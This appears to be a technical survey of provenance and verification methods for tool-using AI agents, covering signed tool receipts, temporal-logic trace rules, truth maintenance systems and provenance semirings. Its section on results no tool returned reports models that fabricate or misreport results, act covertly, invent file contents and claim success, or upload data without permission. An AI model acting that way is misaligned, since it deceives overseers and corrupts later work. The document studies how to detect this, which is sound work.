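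Most of the 71 works in the survey handle one part of the problem. Systems that check citations test whether a source supports a claim, but mainly for retrieved documents and final answers. Security systems track where the values in a tool call came from, but often don't check whether the sources support them. None of the surveyed benchmarks tests the whole chain from source to action. The works on recording systems do not describe signing the logs or otherwise protecting them from later changes, so a reader has to trust whoever holds the log. Wang and colleagues found the works by following citations from fifteen starting points and may have missed others.

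### Results that no tool returned

A provenance record can be complete and accurate while the agent tells its user something else. The model writes the final message, and it can report a result that no tool returned.

According to the news site Forkast, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes such a case, in which the model GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to present an equation as computed and verified, although the model had not done that work. OpenAI also estimated that in about 0.25% of coding tasks taken from its own employees, the model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports. Making up research results is one of OpenAI's examples of such behaviour, but the figure also covers other misbehaviour, such as uploading sensitive data without permission.

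One scenario in Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* tests whether a model misreports measurements that it takes with one tool and sends to an auditor with another. Because both the reading and the report pass through tools, software could compare them without relying on the model. Across 24 environments that tested various kinds of covert action, GPT-5 acted covertly in 2.46% of cases on average and the older model o3 in 5.12%.

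A fabricated result can also become a source for later work. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that could not download a file, invented its contents, saved them locally and reported success. Any agent that later opens the file will have a genuine record of reading it, even though the contents were invented. A provenance record would show that the first agent wrote the file rather than downloading it.

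The surrounding software can also cause fabrication. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) found fabrication rates from 0 to 42.5% across 13 models. In 462 of 469 runs in which a commercial model had called no tool, the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same response. The runtime accepted the answer, which gave the result the model had predicted, and ended the run without executing the request. Qwen2.5-14B requested tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with a different interface. These models are now old, but a new model could fail in the same way in a badly designed runtime.

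Instructions can help when a tool responds but returns nothing usable. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) compared several and found that the effective ones named an alternative to answering, such as reporting that the value is unavailable.

### Signed receipts for tool calls

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, presents NabaOS, a system that checks an agent's message against signed records of its tool calls. After each call, the runtime creates a receipt with an identifier, the name of the tool, the time, the number of results and key facts from the output, such as names and prices. It then computes a signature:

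signature = HMAC-SHA256(K, identifier | tool name | h(input) | h(output) | time)

Here h is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. HMAC combines the message with a secret key K to produce a code that nobody can feasibly compute without the key. The runtime holds K and the model never sees it, so the model cannot create a valid receipt even if it invents a receipt number.

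The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's identifier. It writes its answer and tags each factual claim with a source, using categories that Basu adapted from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy. A claim may come directly from a tool, from an inference, from a comparison, from an outside source such as a website, or from a search that found nothing. A final category is for claims without evidence.

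A checker then compares the tags with the receipts. For a direct claim, it looks up the receipt, verifies the signature and compares the claim's numbers and facts with the receipt's. For a claim that a search found nothing, it checks that the tool returned no results. For an inference, it checks only that the premises exist. The inference "The account is Harlow's" would therefore pass if the receipt contained a registry entry for the account, even if the entry was wrong or the reasoning was poor. Basu states that NabaOS does not detect faulty tools or faulty reasoning.

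The signature's protection has two limits. Basu writes that it covers the number of results, but the published formula omits both that number and the extracted facts. To be safe, a checker would have to recompute them from the full output, whose fingerprint the formula does include. HMAC also uses the same key for signing and checking, so anyone who can verify a receipt can forge one. The receipts therefore protect against forgery by the model but not by the company that runs the agent. An outside auditor would need a method with separate keys for signing and checking.

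To test the system, Basu built 1,800 scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Each contains a request, simulated tool outputs and an agent's response. In 1,200 of them, Basu inserted an error into an otherwise correct response, using each of six error types 200 times. The other 600 contain no error. The strongest competing method was a small classifier that predicts errors from features of the response.

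| Inserted error | NabaOS detected | Classifier detected |
|---|---|---|
| Reference to a tool call that never happened | 94.2% | 65% |
| Wrong number of results | 87.6% | 71% |
| Wrong fact from a tool's output | 89.1% | 68% |
| Inference presented as a fact from a tool | 82.3% | 72% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool returned results | 91.3% | 60% |
| Citation of a page the agent never opened | 78.4% | 58% |

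NabaOS raised a false alarm on 4% of the scenarios without errors, compared with 10% for the classifier, and added about 12 milliseconds per response. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but this is inconsistent with the detection rates for the six types, which are equally common and average 87.2%.

NabaOS is less reliable at detecting inferences presented as facts because it depends partly on the model's own tags. If the model tags an inference as a tool's output, the checker has to rely on rough comparisons between the claim and the receipt. About 92% of Claude's responses included the tags, as did 88% of GPT-4's and 85% of those from open-weight models, but these figures don't measure whether the tags were right. The system treats a response without tags as having no evidence, though it can still detect missing tool calls and wrong counts.

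### What inserted errors cannot show

Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler than the inserted ones and may occur in different proportions. Each type of inserted error also breaks a rule that NabaOS was built to enforce, so the test shows that the checks mostly work on the errors they were designed for.

The tags may also be less useful on real errors than on errors that a researcher inserts into a finished response. A model that mistakes its own conclusion for something it read, as several open-weight models did in the reality-monitoring experiments, will probably tag the conclusion as a tool's output. Inserted errors do not come from this kind of confusion.

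Two thirds of the benchmark's scenarios contain errors, which makes false alarms look less important than they would be in use. Suppose one response in a hundred contained an error. Among 10,000 responses, a checker with Basu's overall rates would flag 91 of the 100 faulty ones and 396 of the 9,900 sound ones. About four in five warnings would be false, and overseers might start to ignore them.

Some real fabrications are also consistent with the receipts. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) studied agents whose tools failed in various ways. The most harmful failures returned a plausible fragment of the data, which the agents did not question. DeepSeek's model fabricated least overall, but still fabricated in 27.2% of the runs where a tool returned partial data. Checks against the tools' outputs worked well on other fabrications but missed most of those based on truncated data, because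 these matched what the agent had received. For example, if a fraud database returned only the first 20 of 300 reports, and none of those 20 mentioned account 7731, a receipt would not expose a false claim that none of the 300 did.

### Rules that need no tags

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, avoid relying on the model's tags. They write rules that ordinary software checks against the trace, which is the list of an agent's tool calls and their results. The rules use linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. One of their examples is

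G(search → F cite)

where G means "at every point" and F means "now or at some later point". The rule requires the agent to follow every search with a citation. A company could similarly require a registry query before any payment. The runtime can check a rule about earlier steps before it executes a call, and could block the payment if the query is missing.

A different rule targets results that no tool returned:

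∀ e ∈ ent(a), e ∈ out(τ)

Here a is the final answer and τ is the trace. The set ent(a) contains the identifiers, file paths and numbers in the answer, and out(τ) contains those in the tools' outputs. The rule requires every item in ent(a) to also be in out(τ).

Elkoussy and Perez tested it on 160 questions about where public Python projects define particular functions and classes. Three models could list folders and read files, and they produced 1,917 usable runs. With an ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered correctly in 49.7% of runs and Gemma-4-31B in 48.8%, but none of these correct answers passed the rule. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that the models were recalling the code from training. Accuracy fell from 52% on the most popular projects to 24% on the least popular, which supports this explanation. An answer from memory may be right about the public version of a project but wrong about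 the copy the agent is working on.

A stricter prompt instructed the models to answer only from evidence they had retrieved, or to refuse. More answers passed, but for the two larger models most of the additional passes were refusals, which satisfy the rule automatically when they contain no names or numbers.

The rule can also accept false answers. "Account 7731 does not belong to Harlow" would pass, because both the number and the name appear in O1. The rule might reject a correct answer because the model joined a folder and a file name from two listings, or counted the lines of a file itself.

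Elkoussy and Perez compared the rule with a language model that judged whether the trace supported each answer. The judge accepted 6.4% of answers and the rule accepted 20.9%, and they agreed on 77.6%. From these figures, only about 2.5% of answers can have passed both tests, so more than half of the answers that the judge accepted had failed the rule. This contradicts Elkoussy and Perez's conclusion that the judge treats passing the rule as necessary but not sufficient. The judge may have been wrong to accept some of those answers, but an overseer would still do better to use the rule to choose which runs to read than to approve or reject answers automatically.

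## Recording why a conclusion is held, and withdrawing it

PROV has no built-in way to record that an agent should stop relying on I1, "the account is Harlow's", after the registry's operator corrects the entry. A truth maintenance system provides one. Jon Doyle built the first system of that name at MIT in the 1970s and published the standard description in 1979.

In *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance* (1978), Doyle explains that many programs of the time mixed deduction with other computation, which left fragments of deductions scattered through the code. To fix this, Doyle divided the program into a problem solver, which draws conclusions, and a separate component, which stores the reason for each conclusion and computes which ones the program should currently believe. In *Truth Maintenance* (1990), McAllester considers this separation the lasting idea, more than any particular mechanism.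 The separation suits agents built on language models, because the second component can be ordinary software. Models do its job badly by themselves. In *NAQD Env* (2026), three models withdrew at most 6% of the conclusions they should have.

### Nodes, labels and justifications

Each statement the problem solver tracks gets a node. The truth maintenance system handles only the nodes. *Building Problem Solvers* (Forbus and de Kleer, 1993), a textbook with working programs, specifies that the system may not examine the statement behind a node. The system therefore can't work out from the registry's reply that the account is Harlow's. The problem solver has to draw that conclusion and report it, with the reasons for it, as a justification.

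The system labels each node IN if the program currently believes it and OUT if not. A justification consists of an in-list of nodes, an out-list of nodes and a conclusion. It is valid when every node on the in-list is IN and every node on the out-list is OUT.

In a notation adapted from Beck (2017), in *Reviewing Justification-Based Truth Maintenance Systems from a Logic Programming Perspective*, with the in-list first and the out-list second, the payment example looks like this:

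```
{}       | {}  →  O1    the registry returned "account 7731 belongs to Harlow"
{}       | {}  →  O3    the order database returned a delivery note
{O1, A1} | {}  →  I1    the account is Harlow's
{O3, A3} | {}  →  I2    the goods arrived
{I1, I2} | {}  →  I3    the invoice may be paid
```

O1 and O3 are premises. Their justifications have empty lists, so they are always valid. This is appropriate because the event record establishes what the tools returned. A1 (the registry is right) and A3 (delivery notes are genuine) are assumptions, which are nodes the problem solver accepts for now without a justification. While both assumptions are in force, all seven nodes are IN.

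Software explains a conclusion by following its justifications backwards. For I3, it would report that the invoice may be paid because the account is Harlow's and the goods arrived, that the account is Harlow's because the registry listed it and the registry is right, and so on. Forbus and de Kleer also attach a note to each justification, such as the name of a logical rule, recording how the problem solver made the step. The system stores the note for people to read and never uses it to compute labels.

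### Why support must not run in a circle

Suppose the agent infers from I1 that account 7731 is safe to use for Harlow's invoices (I4). Weeks later, having lost track of where I4 came from, it infers from I4 that the account must be Harlow's. The record now contains two further justifications:

```
{I1} | {}  →  I4
{I4} | {}  →  I1
```

If these were the only two justifications in the record, the validity rule would allow both nodes to be OUT or both to be IN. When both are OUT, neither justification is valid, so neither label has to change. Both justifications are valid when both nodes are IN, but each conclusion is then supported only by the other. An agent could come to believe anything this way, so Doyle's system has to exclude the labelling with both nodes IN.

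Beck states the requirement as two conditions on the set of nodes that are IN:

- The set is closed if it contains the conclusion of every valid justification.
- The set is founded if its members can stand in an order in which each one has a valid justification whose in-list contains only earlier members. Assumptions in force need no justification and can come first.

A set that meets both conditions is admissible. In the payment example, the order O1, O3, A1, A3, I1, I2, I3 shows that the set is founded. The pair I1 and I4 alone has no such order, because each needs the other to come before it. A node's well-founded support is a chain of justifications that leads to it from premises and assumptions without circling back. Philosophers disagree about whether beliefs need foundations of this kind or only need to fit well with one another.

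A node may have several justifications, but the system picks one valid justification as the current support for each derived IN node. These supports must never form a loop.

### Withdrawing a conclusion

When the problem solver gives up an assumption, the procedure in Forbus and de Kleer has two phases:

1. Label the assumption OUT. Then label OUT every node whose current support uses a node that has just gone OUT, and repeat until there are no more.
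2. Go back over the nodes that went OUT and check all their other justifications. If one of them is valid, label the node IN again with that justification as its support, and check whether this restores any further nodes.

When the registry's operator writes that the entry was wrong, the agent gives up A1. The current support for I1 uses A1, so I1 goes OUT. The support for I3 uses I1, so I3 goes OUT too. The system doesn't reach I2, whose support uses only O3 and A3. It doesn't reach O1 either, because it moves only from premises to conclusions. In the second phase it finds no other justification for A1, I1 or I3, so all three stay OUT.

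Looking for a replacement as soon as a node loses its support would be quicker, but Forbus and de Kleer show why this fails when justifications form a loop. *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems* (Shapiro, 1998), an overview of the field, describes retraction in this quicker form, in which the system leaves a node alone if it has another justification. If we add I4 and its two justifications to the payment example and withdraw A1 again, I1 loses its support, but I4 is still IN and offers a replacement. I1 then stays IN because of I4, and I4 stays IN because of I1. The agent would then pay the invoice because of a conclusion it had drawn from the faulty registry entry. The two-phase procedure avoids this because both nodes are already OUT when the search for replacements begins.

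The system keeps the justifications of OUT nodes. If the operator writes again to say that the correction was a mistake, the problem solver reinstates A1, and I1 and I3 return to IN without repeating the inference. Doyle's contemporaries valued this mainly because it saved computing time. In one of Forbus and de Kleer's examples, the inference is a computationally demanding engineering simulation.

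Relabelling itself takes little computation. McAllester notes that, without out-lists, the time to compute the labels grows linearly with the size of the record. *Grounded Continuation* (2026), which tracks dependencies in conversations with language models, also reports a linear-time procedure that calls no model. Almeida and Casals (2026) argue in *From Doyle to AGM* that builders of current agents can learn from the systems of the 1970s and 1980s because those systems' designers paid close attention to running time.

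### Defaults and out-lists

So far the problem solver has had to decide for itself to give up A1. An out-list can make the withdrawal automatic. Let C1 be the statement "a correction to this entry is on file", and give A1 a justification of its own:

```
{} | {C1}  →  A1
```

This says that the registry entry is right unless a correction is on file. A1 is now a default: the system labels it IN for as long as C1 is OUT. When the operator's message arrives, the runtime records it as a premise M and adds a justification for C1:

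```
{M} | {}  →  C1
```

Beck's version of the procedure first sets aside the labels of C1 and every node that depends on it, directly or indirectly (A1, I1 and I3), then works out new ones. C1 has a valid justification and goes IN. The only justification for A1 is no longer valid, so A1 goes OUT, followed by I1 and I3. Gaining one belief has made the program lose three others, although nothing was deleted. Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic, because in ordinary (monotonic) logic additional premises never remove a conclusion.

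C1 is OUT whenever the record contains no support for it, whether the agent searched for corrections and found none or never searched. An overseer who sees A1 labelled IN should therefore check whether the event record contains a search.

An overseer can also use out-lists to withdraw a step of reasoning whose premises are all true. If the model mistakes Harlow Catering for Harlow, O1 and A1 are both true and only the step to I1 is wrong. Doyle gave no explicit way to remove a justification, but Beck describes how to simulate removal. The system stores each justification with an extra node on its out-list, which for I1 could mean "an overseer has rejected this step". To reject the step, the overseer makes that node a premise, and I1 goes OUT. To restore it, someone must add a new copy of the justification with a new node, so the record grows each time someone changes their mind. Beck counts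 this as a drawback and offers a procedure that deletes the justification instead. For auditing, though, a record of who rejected what is probably worth the extra storage.

Out-lists cause problems when they form loops. Suppose a letter from the bank conflicts with the registry, and the agent records each source as right by default unless the other is right. Two sets of beliefs are then admissible, one in which the registry is right and one in which the letter is right, and the labels depend on the order in which the software processes the nodes. Two overseers who ran the same record through different software could get different answers about whether to pay.

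A node that must be IN exactly when it is OUT has no admissible label. Beck shows that Doyle's procedure would still label such a node IN, with itself as its support, and that a slightly longer loop can keep the procedure running forever. Deciding whether a record with out-lists has any admissible set is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Forbus and de Kleer found systems with out-lists "surprisingly hard to use" and left them out of their programs. Instead, they treat a default as an ordinary assumption that the problem solver withdraws when it causes a contradiction.

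The single out-list in the payment example does not cause this trouble, because nothing that depends on A1 leads back to C1. A designer could allow out-lists only where this holds, or leave them out. *AutoResearch* (2026), a system of language-model agents for research, keeps a ledger of claims and their evidence that corresponds exactly to Doyle's system without out-lists.

### Tracing a contradiction to its assumptions

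Truth maintenance grew out of a problem with search. A program that tries out assumptions will sometimes reach a contradiction and have to give one up. The simplest policy is chronological backtracking, which gives up the most recent assumption first. Shapiro describes a program that has accepted 100 assertions when the 101st reveals a contradiction. It withdraws the 100th, then the 99th, and so on, trying again each time. If the third assertion caused the contradiction, the program makes 98 withdrawals to find it, 97 of them unnecessary.

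With recorded justifications, a program can go straight to the assumptions involved, a method known as dependency-directed backtracking. Suppose the registry's operator has not written, and the agent asks the bank about account 7731. The bank replies that the account belongs to a private customer (O5). Assuming that the bank's records are right (A5), the agent infers that the account is not Harlow's (I5). The problem solver reports that I1 and I5 cannot both hold, by adding a justification for a special contradiction node:

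```
{O5, A5} | {}  →  I5
{I1, I5} | {}  →  contradiction
```

The system follows the current supports back from the contradiction node. I1 leads to O1 and A1, and I5 leads to O5 and A5. O1 and O5 are premises that report what the tools returned, so the candidates for withdrawal are A1 and A5. Chronological backtracking would instead start with the most recent assumption. If the agent had looked up the delivery note after hearing from the bank but before noticing the conflict, the most recent assumption would be A3, and the agent would withdraw I2 for no reason.

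The trace doesn't show which suspect is wrong. According to Shapiro, systems of this kind can find the possible suspects, but how to choose among them is much less clear. One system, SNeBR, shows them all to the user. Doyle's system chose one by a rule of thumb based on the structure of the arguments, then added justifications to prevent the contradiction. Beck points out that the resulting beliefs may not be admissible under the original justifications. In an audit, a payment decision could then depend on a reason that neither a tool nor the model had supplied. Where money is at stake, it seems better to follow SNeBR and ask a person to choose between the registry and the bank.

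Withdrawing one suspect assumption may not be enough, either. Forbus and de Kleer warn that the trace covers only the current support of each node. If I1 had a second justification that did not use A1, I1 would come back IN after A1 was withdrawn, and the contradiction would return. The problem solver would then have to trace the contradiction again. Assumption-based systems, a later design, avoid this repeated tracing by storing with each conclusion every set of assumptions sufficient to support it.

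### What the labels leave open

OUT means that the record contains no valid support for a statement. It does not mean that the statement is false. Forbus and de Kleer represent a claim and its denial as two separate nodes, which allows four combinations, and each could arise while the agent deals with Harlow's invoice:

| "The account is Harlow's" | "The account is not Harlow's" | When this would arise |
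|---|---|---|
| IN | OUT | The agent has only the registry's reply |
| IN | IN | The bank contradicts the registry, and the agent has withdrawn neither assumption |
| OUT | IN | The agent has withdrawn A1 and still trusts the bank |
| OUT | OUT | The agent has withdrawn A1 and has not asked the bank |

In the last case, the agent has no grounds for paying into account 7731 or for accusing Harlow of giving a false account number. The operator's message that the entry was wrong might justify concluding that the account is someone else's. If so, the model has to draw that conclusion and the runtime has to record it, because withdrawing A1 does neither.

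An IN label means only that the recorded reasons support the statement if the premises are true and the steps are good. The system checks neither condition. If the registry is wrong and nobody has reported the error, I1 stays IN. If the problem solver reports that the goods arrived because the registry lists account 7731, the system accepts that justification too. Shapiro notes that in such a system, no logical principle connects a statement to its justification.

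Doyle (1983), in *The Ins and Outs of Reason Maintenance*, writes that the system keeps beliefs in agreement with their recorded justifications but does not maintain consistency "in any important sense", despite its reputation for doing so. A claim and its denial can both stay IN until the problem solver reports that they conflict. Doyle had come to prefer the name "reason maintenance", calling it "less deceptive".

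### When a language model draws the conclusions

*Keep Your Receipts* (2026), a study of networks of facts built by AI agents, observes that researchers have long known how to withdraw conclusions when the justifications are correct. When the problem solver is a language model, the hard part is getting correct justifications.

Older systems could record the reasons for a conclusion with almost no extra work. One of Forbus and de Kleer's examples has a rule that graduate students are underpaid and overworked, and a statement that Robbie is a graduate student. When the program applies the rule to conclude that Robbie is underpaid and overworked, it can record exactly what it used. The rule is itself a node on the in-list, which holds the nodes that must be believed for the conclusion to stand, so withdrawing the rule also withdraws the conclusion.

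A language model does not apply explicit rules, and the runtime records only what the prompt contained, not which parts of it the model used. If the runtime put everything in the prompt on the in-list, an error in any one tool result would withdraw every conclusion from that call, including those that did not depend on it. The runtime could instead ask the model which premises it used. But if the model names O1 and omits A1, the operator's message leaves I1 and I3 IN, and nothing in the record looks wrong. A1 is easy to omit because the prompt never states it. The runtime could reduce this risk by adding the assumption that a tool is right to every conclusion that cites the tool. It could not do the same for assumptions about the world, such as that Harlow has not changed banks since the registry's last update. *Keep Your Receipts* tested how safe it is to assume that the premises recorded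 for a language model's conclusions are the right ones, and found that the assumption holds unevenly.

Recognising when two statements are the same is also harder with a language model. A program that works with formulas can compare them symbol by symbol and use a single node for each. A language model may write "the account is Harlow's" one day and "Harlow banks at 7731" another. If the runtime gives each sentence its own node and fails to link the second to A1, the second stays IN when the first goes OUT, and the agent still has a reason to pay. If the runtime merges sentences too readily, it may treat Harlow and Harlow Catering as one company, and evidence about either would then support claims about both. The same problem affects out-lists. If the model does not recognise the operator's message as a correction to this particular entry, C1 stays OUT and the agent keeps the default.

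Contradictions are harder to detect for similar reasons. Software can easily detect that a formula conflicts with its negation, but detecting that "the account belongs to a private customer" conflicts with "the account is Harlow's" requires a judgement about meaning. *TRACE* (2026), which governs the shared memory of groups of agents, uses a model to propose earlier statements that a new observation might invalidate, then checks those proposals against the original observations. For instance, a later conversation about train travel should not invalidate an existing itinerary, but a confirmed change of destination can invalidate a recommendation made for the old destination. Both steps rely on a model's judgement, and *TRACE* does not guarantee that it will find every dependency the agent left unstated.

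Restoring a conclusion is also different with a language model. A fixed rule gives the same result each time, so an old program lost nothing by reusing a stored inference. A language model may not reach the same conclusion again from the same material, and *Keep Your Receipts* found that assuming otherwise fails badly. When A1 comes back into force and I3 returns to IN, the agent regains a conclusion that the model drew once and might not draw today. A second model can judge whether the evidence supports I3, but *Keep Your Receipts* points out that this is a different question from whether the original model would still have produced it. Support is usually the more important question for someone reviewing a payment, so the second model's opinion may still be useful.

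A label affects only software that checks it. The problem solvers of the 1970s could check whether a node was IN before using it. A language model works from the text in its prompt, so if the words "account verified" are still there, it may act on them even though I1 has gone OUT. The runtime therefore has to remove or mark withdrawn statements when it assembles the next prompt. It can also check I3's label before executing the payment, so that the outcome does not depend on how the model handles the change.

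## Conclusions with more than one support

So far in the payment example, only the registry's reply supports the agent's conclusion that account 7731 is Harlow's (I1). Suppose the agent also runs a name check, which compares a name and an account number with the banks' own records, and gets a match (observation O2). If the agent assumes the name check is right (assumption A2), I1 has a second support. When the registry's operator writes that the entry was wrong, the agent gives up A1 but still has grounds for paying.

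Relabelling handles this case correctly. I1 and I3 go OUT with A1, then return to IN because of the name check. But I3 has the same label before and after, so an overseer can't tell from the label that the payment has lost one of its two supports, or which assumptions it still needs.

### Labels that list sets of assumptions

*An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a truth maintenance system that labels each conclusion with every minimal set of assumptions sufficient to support it, rather than with IN or OUT. The system also records nogoods, which are sets of assumptions that lead to a contradiction.

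Every label must meet four conditions:

- It is sound: given the recorded justifications, the conclusion follows from each set in the label.
- It is consistent: no set in the label contains a nogood.
- It is complete: any consistent set of assumptions that supports the conclusion contains at least one set from the label.
- It is minimal: no set in the label contains another.

A conclusion therefore holds under a consistent choice of assumptions exactly when that choice contains one of the sets in its label.

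To compute a conclusion's label, the system takes each justification and merges one set from each premise's label, in every combination. It pools the merged sets from all the conclusion's justifications, then removes any set that contains another set or a nogood. If the label has changed, the system updates the conclusions that depend on it.

The three observations need no assumptions, so their labels contain only the empty set. The other labels follow:

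| Statement | Justifications | Label |
|---|---|---|
| O1, O2, O3 (what the tools returned) | Event record | {} |
| I1 (the account is Harlow's) | O1 and A1; O2 and A2 | {A1}, {A2} |
| I2 (the goods arrived) | O3 and A3 | {A3} |
| I3 (the invoice may be paid) | I1 and I2 | {A1, A3}, {A2, A3} |

When the agent withdraws A1, the software leaves all labels unchanged and checks whether the remaining assumptions, A2 and A3, contain a set from I3's label. They do, so I3 stands. An overseer can also see in advance that both sets include A3 (delivery notes are genuine), so without A3 the payment has no support, however often the agent checks the account. A careful overseer might therefore ask for better proof of delivery before asking for a third check on the account.

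One of de Kleer's examples shows both kinds of deletion, neither of which occurred in the labels above. A program infers y = 0 from x + y = 1 and x = 1. The label for x + y = 1 is {A, B}, {B, C, D}, and the label for x = 1 is {A, C}, {D, E}. Merging each set in the first label with each set in the second gives {A, B, C}, {A, B, C, D}, {A, B, D, E} and {B, C, D, E}. The system strikes out {A, B, C, D} because it contains {A, B, C}, and {A, B, D, E} because it contains the nogood {A, B, E}. The label for y = 0 is then {A, B, C}, {B, C, D, E}.

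### Keeping both sides of a contradiction

Suppose the bank now replies, as in the earlier conflict, that the account belongs to a private customer. The agent assumes that the bank's records are right (A5) and infers that the account is not Harlow's (I5). I1 and I5 cannot both be true, so the system records two nogoods, {A1, A5} and {A2, A5}.

Doyle's system would have to give up an assumption before the agent went on, but de Kleer's leaves the labels of I1 and I5 unchanged and blocks only the conclusions that need both. A model might combine the two claims and infer that Harlow is a private individual (I6). The merged sets for I6 are {A1, A5} and {A2, A5}. Both are nogoods, so its label is empty, and no choice of assumptions supports it. An overseer can still compare what follows if the registry is right with what follows if the bank is right. Almeida and Casals count this kind of what-if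 analysis among the system's main advantages.

Circular support needs no special procedure either. In the earlier example, the agent inferred I4 from I1 and later inferred I1 from I4. Any set passed around this loop returns to I1 unchanged or with more members, so it adds nothing to the label. If neither conclusion has outside support, both labels are empty.

Permanent withdrawal is more awkward. To make a justification removable, de Kleer adds an extra assumption to it, and someone who later wants to reject the justification declares that assumption a nogood. Undoing the rejection can take a lot of computation, because the system has to restore every set of assumptions that the nogood had removed from any label. If the registry's operator might change their mind again, it is better to leave A1 out of the current assumptions than to declare it a nogood.

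### How labels grow

With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible sets, and labels can grow exponentially. If a report depends on 20 facts, each confirmed by two sources, the record needs only 41 justifications, two for each fact and one for the report. But each minimal set for the report contains one source for each fact, so the label contains 2²⁰ sets, or more than a million. None of these sets contains another, so the system can't remove any as redundant.

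De Kleer considered the design practical even with 1,000 assumptions. Labels store only minimal sets, and in many search problems small nogoods rule out most combinations early. Well-corroborated evidence is harder to handle because sources that agree produce few nogoods.

Forbus and de Kleer advise introducing as few assumptions as possible, and they consider the older kind of system more efficient when assumptions rarely change. A designer could follow this advice by using one assumption for the whole registry instead of one for each entry. The labels would be shorter, but one bad entry would cast doubt on every supplier's account.

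Another option is to limit the size of the labels. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system that checks language models' proposals before they can change cloud infrastructure. The system handles at most 64 observations at a time and stores at most 64 sets in a label. When it reaches a limit, it may miss a valid support and block a sound change, but it does not approve an unsupported one.

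### The same structure in databases

Database researchers developed a similar structure to describe how a query's result depends on the stored rows. In *Provenance Semirings*, Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) give each row a variable and compute a polynomial for each result. Plus means that either of two supports is enough, and times means that the result needs both. As *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011) explains, 1 stands for data that is always available and 0 for data that is absent.

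In the payment example, the assumptions become variables and the observations become 1:

I1 = a₁ + a₂

I2 = a₃

I3 = (a₁ + a₂) × a₃ = a₁a₃ + a₂a₃

Each term of the last polynomial matches a set in I3's label. To withdraw A1, the software sets a₁ to 0, which leaves a₂a₃.

Green and colleagues use an example to show why a list of sources is not enough. Two results of the same query have the polynomials 2r² + rs and 2s² + rs. Rows r and s contribute to both, so their lists of contributing rows would be identical. But the query can derive the first result from r alone and the second from s alone, so if s turns out to be wrong, only the first survives. The PROV lines for the payment have the same gap. If they state that I1 derives from O1 and from O2, a reader can't tell whether I1 needs both.

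A polynomial also contains details that a label leaves out. The expression 2r² + rs records three derivations, two that use r twice and one that uses r and s. Dropping the coefficients and exponents gives r + rs, a simpler form that *Query By Provenance* (2016) relates to older ways of recording provenance. The absorption law in *Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* (2022), a×b + a = a, then reduces this to r, which has the same effect as removing any set that contains a smaller one.

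*AutoResearch* sets out the correspondence in order to explain its own ledger of research claims:

| De Kleer's system | Provenance polynomials |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Variable |
| Set in a label | Term |
| Label | Polynomial in its simplified form |
| Leaving out an assumption | Setting its variable to false |
| Nogood | No counterpart |
| Many choices of assumptions at once | One choice of values at a time |

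The correspondence does not cover contradictions, because these polynomials have no negation and so cannot express that A1 and A5 exclude each other. The *AutoResearch* ledger has no nogoods either and only marks a contradicted claim as contested.

The ledger's developers tested it on simulated research projects. A simple rule that withdrew every claim that depended directly or indirectly on rejected evidence wrongly withdrew 30.3% of the claims that still had another complete support. The ledger wrongly withdrew none of these claims when its record of dependencies was correct.

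Errors in the record, however, led to many wrong approvals. When the developers recorded every joint requirement as a set of alternatives, 57.1% of the manuscript statements that should have been blocked stayed approved. Adding 10% false support links left 23.4% approved, because a false link looks like a second support. The exact figures depend on how the developers generated the projects. But a language model that reports its own premises will often have to judge whether a conclusion needs two of them together or only one, and a wrong answer can leave a bad payment approved.

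### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the agent looks up Harlow's phone number in the registry and calls it, and the person who answers confirms account 7731 (O4). The call supports I1 only if that person is honest and works for Harlow (A4), and only if the registry listed the right number, which is part of A1. The system removes the merged set, {A1, A4}, because it contains {A1}, so I1's label doesn't change. This is the right result because a fraudster who could change the account number in the registry could probably change the phone number too.

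The result depends on how broadly the runtime defines A1. If it used separate assumptions for the account number and the phone number, the call would add a new set to I1's label. An overseer would see an extra support, even though one fraudster could have falsified both fields.

A label contains no probabilities, so it cannot stop a model from giving the call too much weight. The rule for updating on evidence is

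odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the agent starts with even odds that the account is Harlow's, and the registry's reply has a likelihood ratio of 9. The odds become 9 to 1, or 90%. If the agent treats the call as separate evidence of the same strength, the odds become 81 to 1, or 98.8%. The apparent risk of paying the wrong account has fallen from 1 in 10 to 1 in 82. If the company required 95% confidence, the agent would now pay.

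The correct ratio for the call has to be calculated given the registry's reply. If whoever falsified the entry also answers the phone, they will confirm the account whether or not it is Harlow's. The ratio is then 1, and the probability stays at 90%. The call would be useful if the only likely error were a mistyped account number, because Harlow's real staff would notice it.

### Testing whether sources are independent

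He and Yu, in *Stored Is Not Supported*, call this problem false corroboration. Their test traces each item back to its root sources, the recognised sources in the record that depend on nothing earlier. If R(u) and R(v) are the root sources of items u and v, the two count as independent only if

R(u) ≠ ∅, R(v) ≠ ∅ and R(u) ∩ R(v) = ∅

Items count as independent only if each has at least one root source and they share none. Without the first condition, a statement from the model's training would count as independent of everything, because it has no recorded source.

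The call fails the test because its phone number came from the registry. The registry's reply and the name check pass if the record shows no common source. The software has to trace each line of reasoning back to its original sources, because two lines can look separate one step back and still share a source further back.

The number of sets in a label is also not always the number of independent supports. I3 has two sets, but a forged delivery note would defeat both. He and Yu's system for cloud infrastructure finds the largest group of complete derivations in which no two share an observation, data channel or failure domain (a part of the infrastructure that can fail as a unit), and counts the derivations in that group. If the rules of inference are sound and the map of domains is accurate, a false conclusion supported by k such derivations requires false data from at least k domains. By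 a similar count, I1 has two independent supports and I3 has one.

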